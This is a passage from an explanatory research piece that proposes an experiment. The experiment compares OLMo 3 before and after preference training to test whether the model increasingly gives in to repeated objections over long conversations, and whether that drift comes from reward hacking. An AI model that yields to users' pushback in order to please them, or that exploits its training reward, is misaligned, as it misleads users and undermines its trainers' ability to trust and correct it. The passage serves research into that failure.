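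Neither team tested long conversations. Tang and colleagues included a pretrained version of OLMo 3 in their 25-turn test, but it often repeated the same reply, so they considered its results unsuitable for comparison. The supervised fine-tuned version would be a better starting point because it can hold a conversation.

Researchers could give this earlier version and the preference-trained version the same recorded conversations and have each write the next reply at turns one, five, ten and 25, with the same system prompt and memory off. Some conversations would contain repeated objections. Others of the same length would contain friendly talk about something else, which would measure the effect of length alone. For example, the earlier version might give in to 20% of objections at turn one and 35% at turn 25, while the preference-trained version goes from 25% to 60%. Drift would then be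 15 points before preference training and 35 points after it, so the training would account for 20 points. If both versions drifted by 15 points, preference training would not be the cause.

The researchers should then let each version continue its own conversations, because small concessions can build on each other. To show that any extra drift was reward hacking, they would also have to score the replies with the reward used in training. If replies that give in at turn 25 score higher than replies that hold firm, but independent judges find them worse, the policy has learned to exploit the reward. If replies that hold firm score higher, the drift must have another cause, such as the model failing to apply at turn 25 what it learned from shorter conversations. Only OpenAI has the earlier versions of GPT-4o and the rewards needed to run this test on it.
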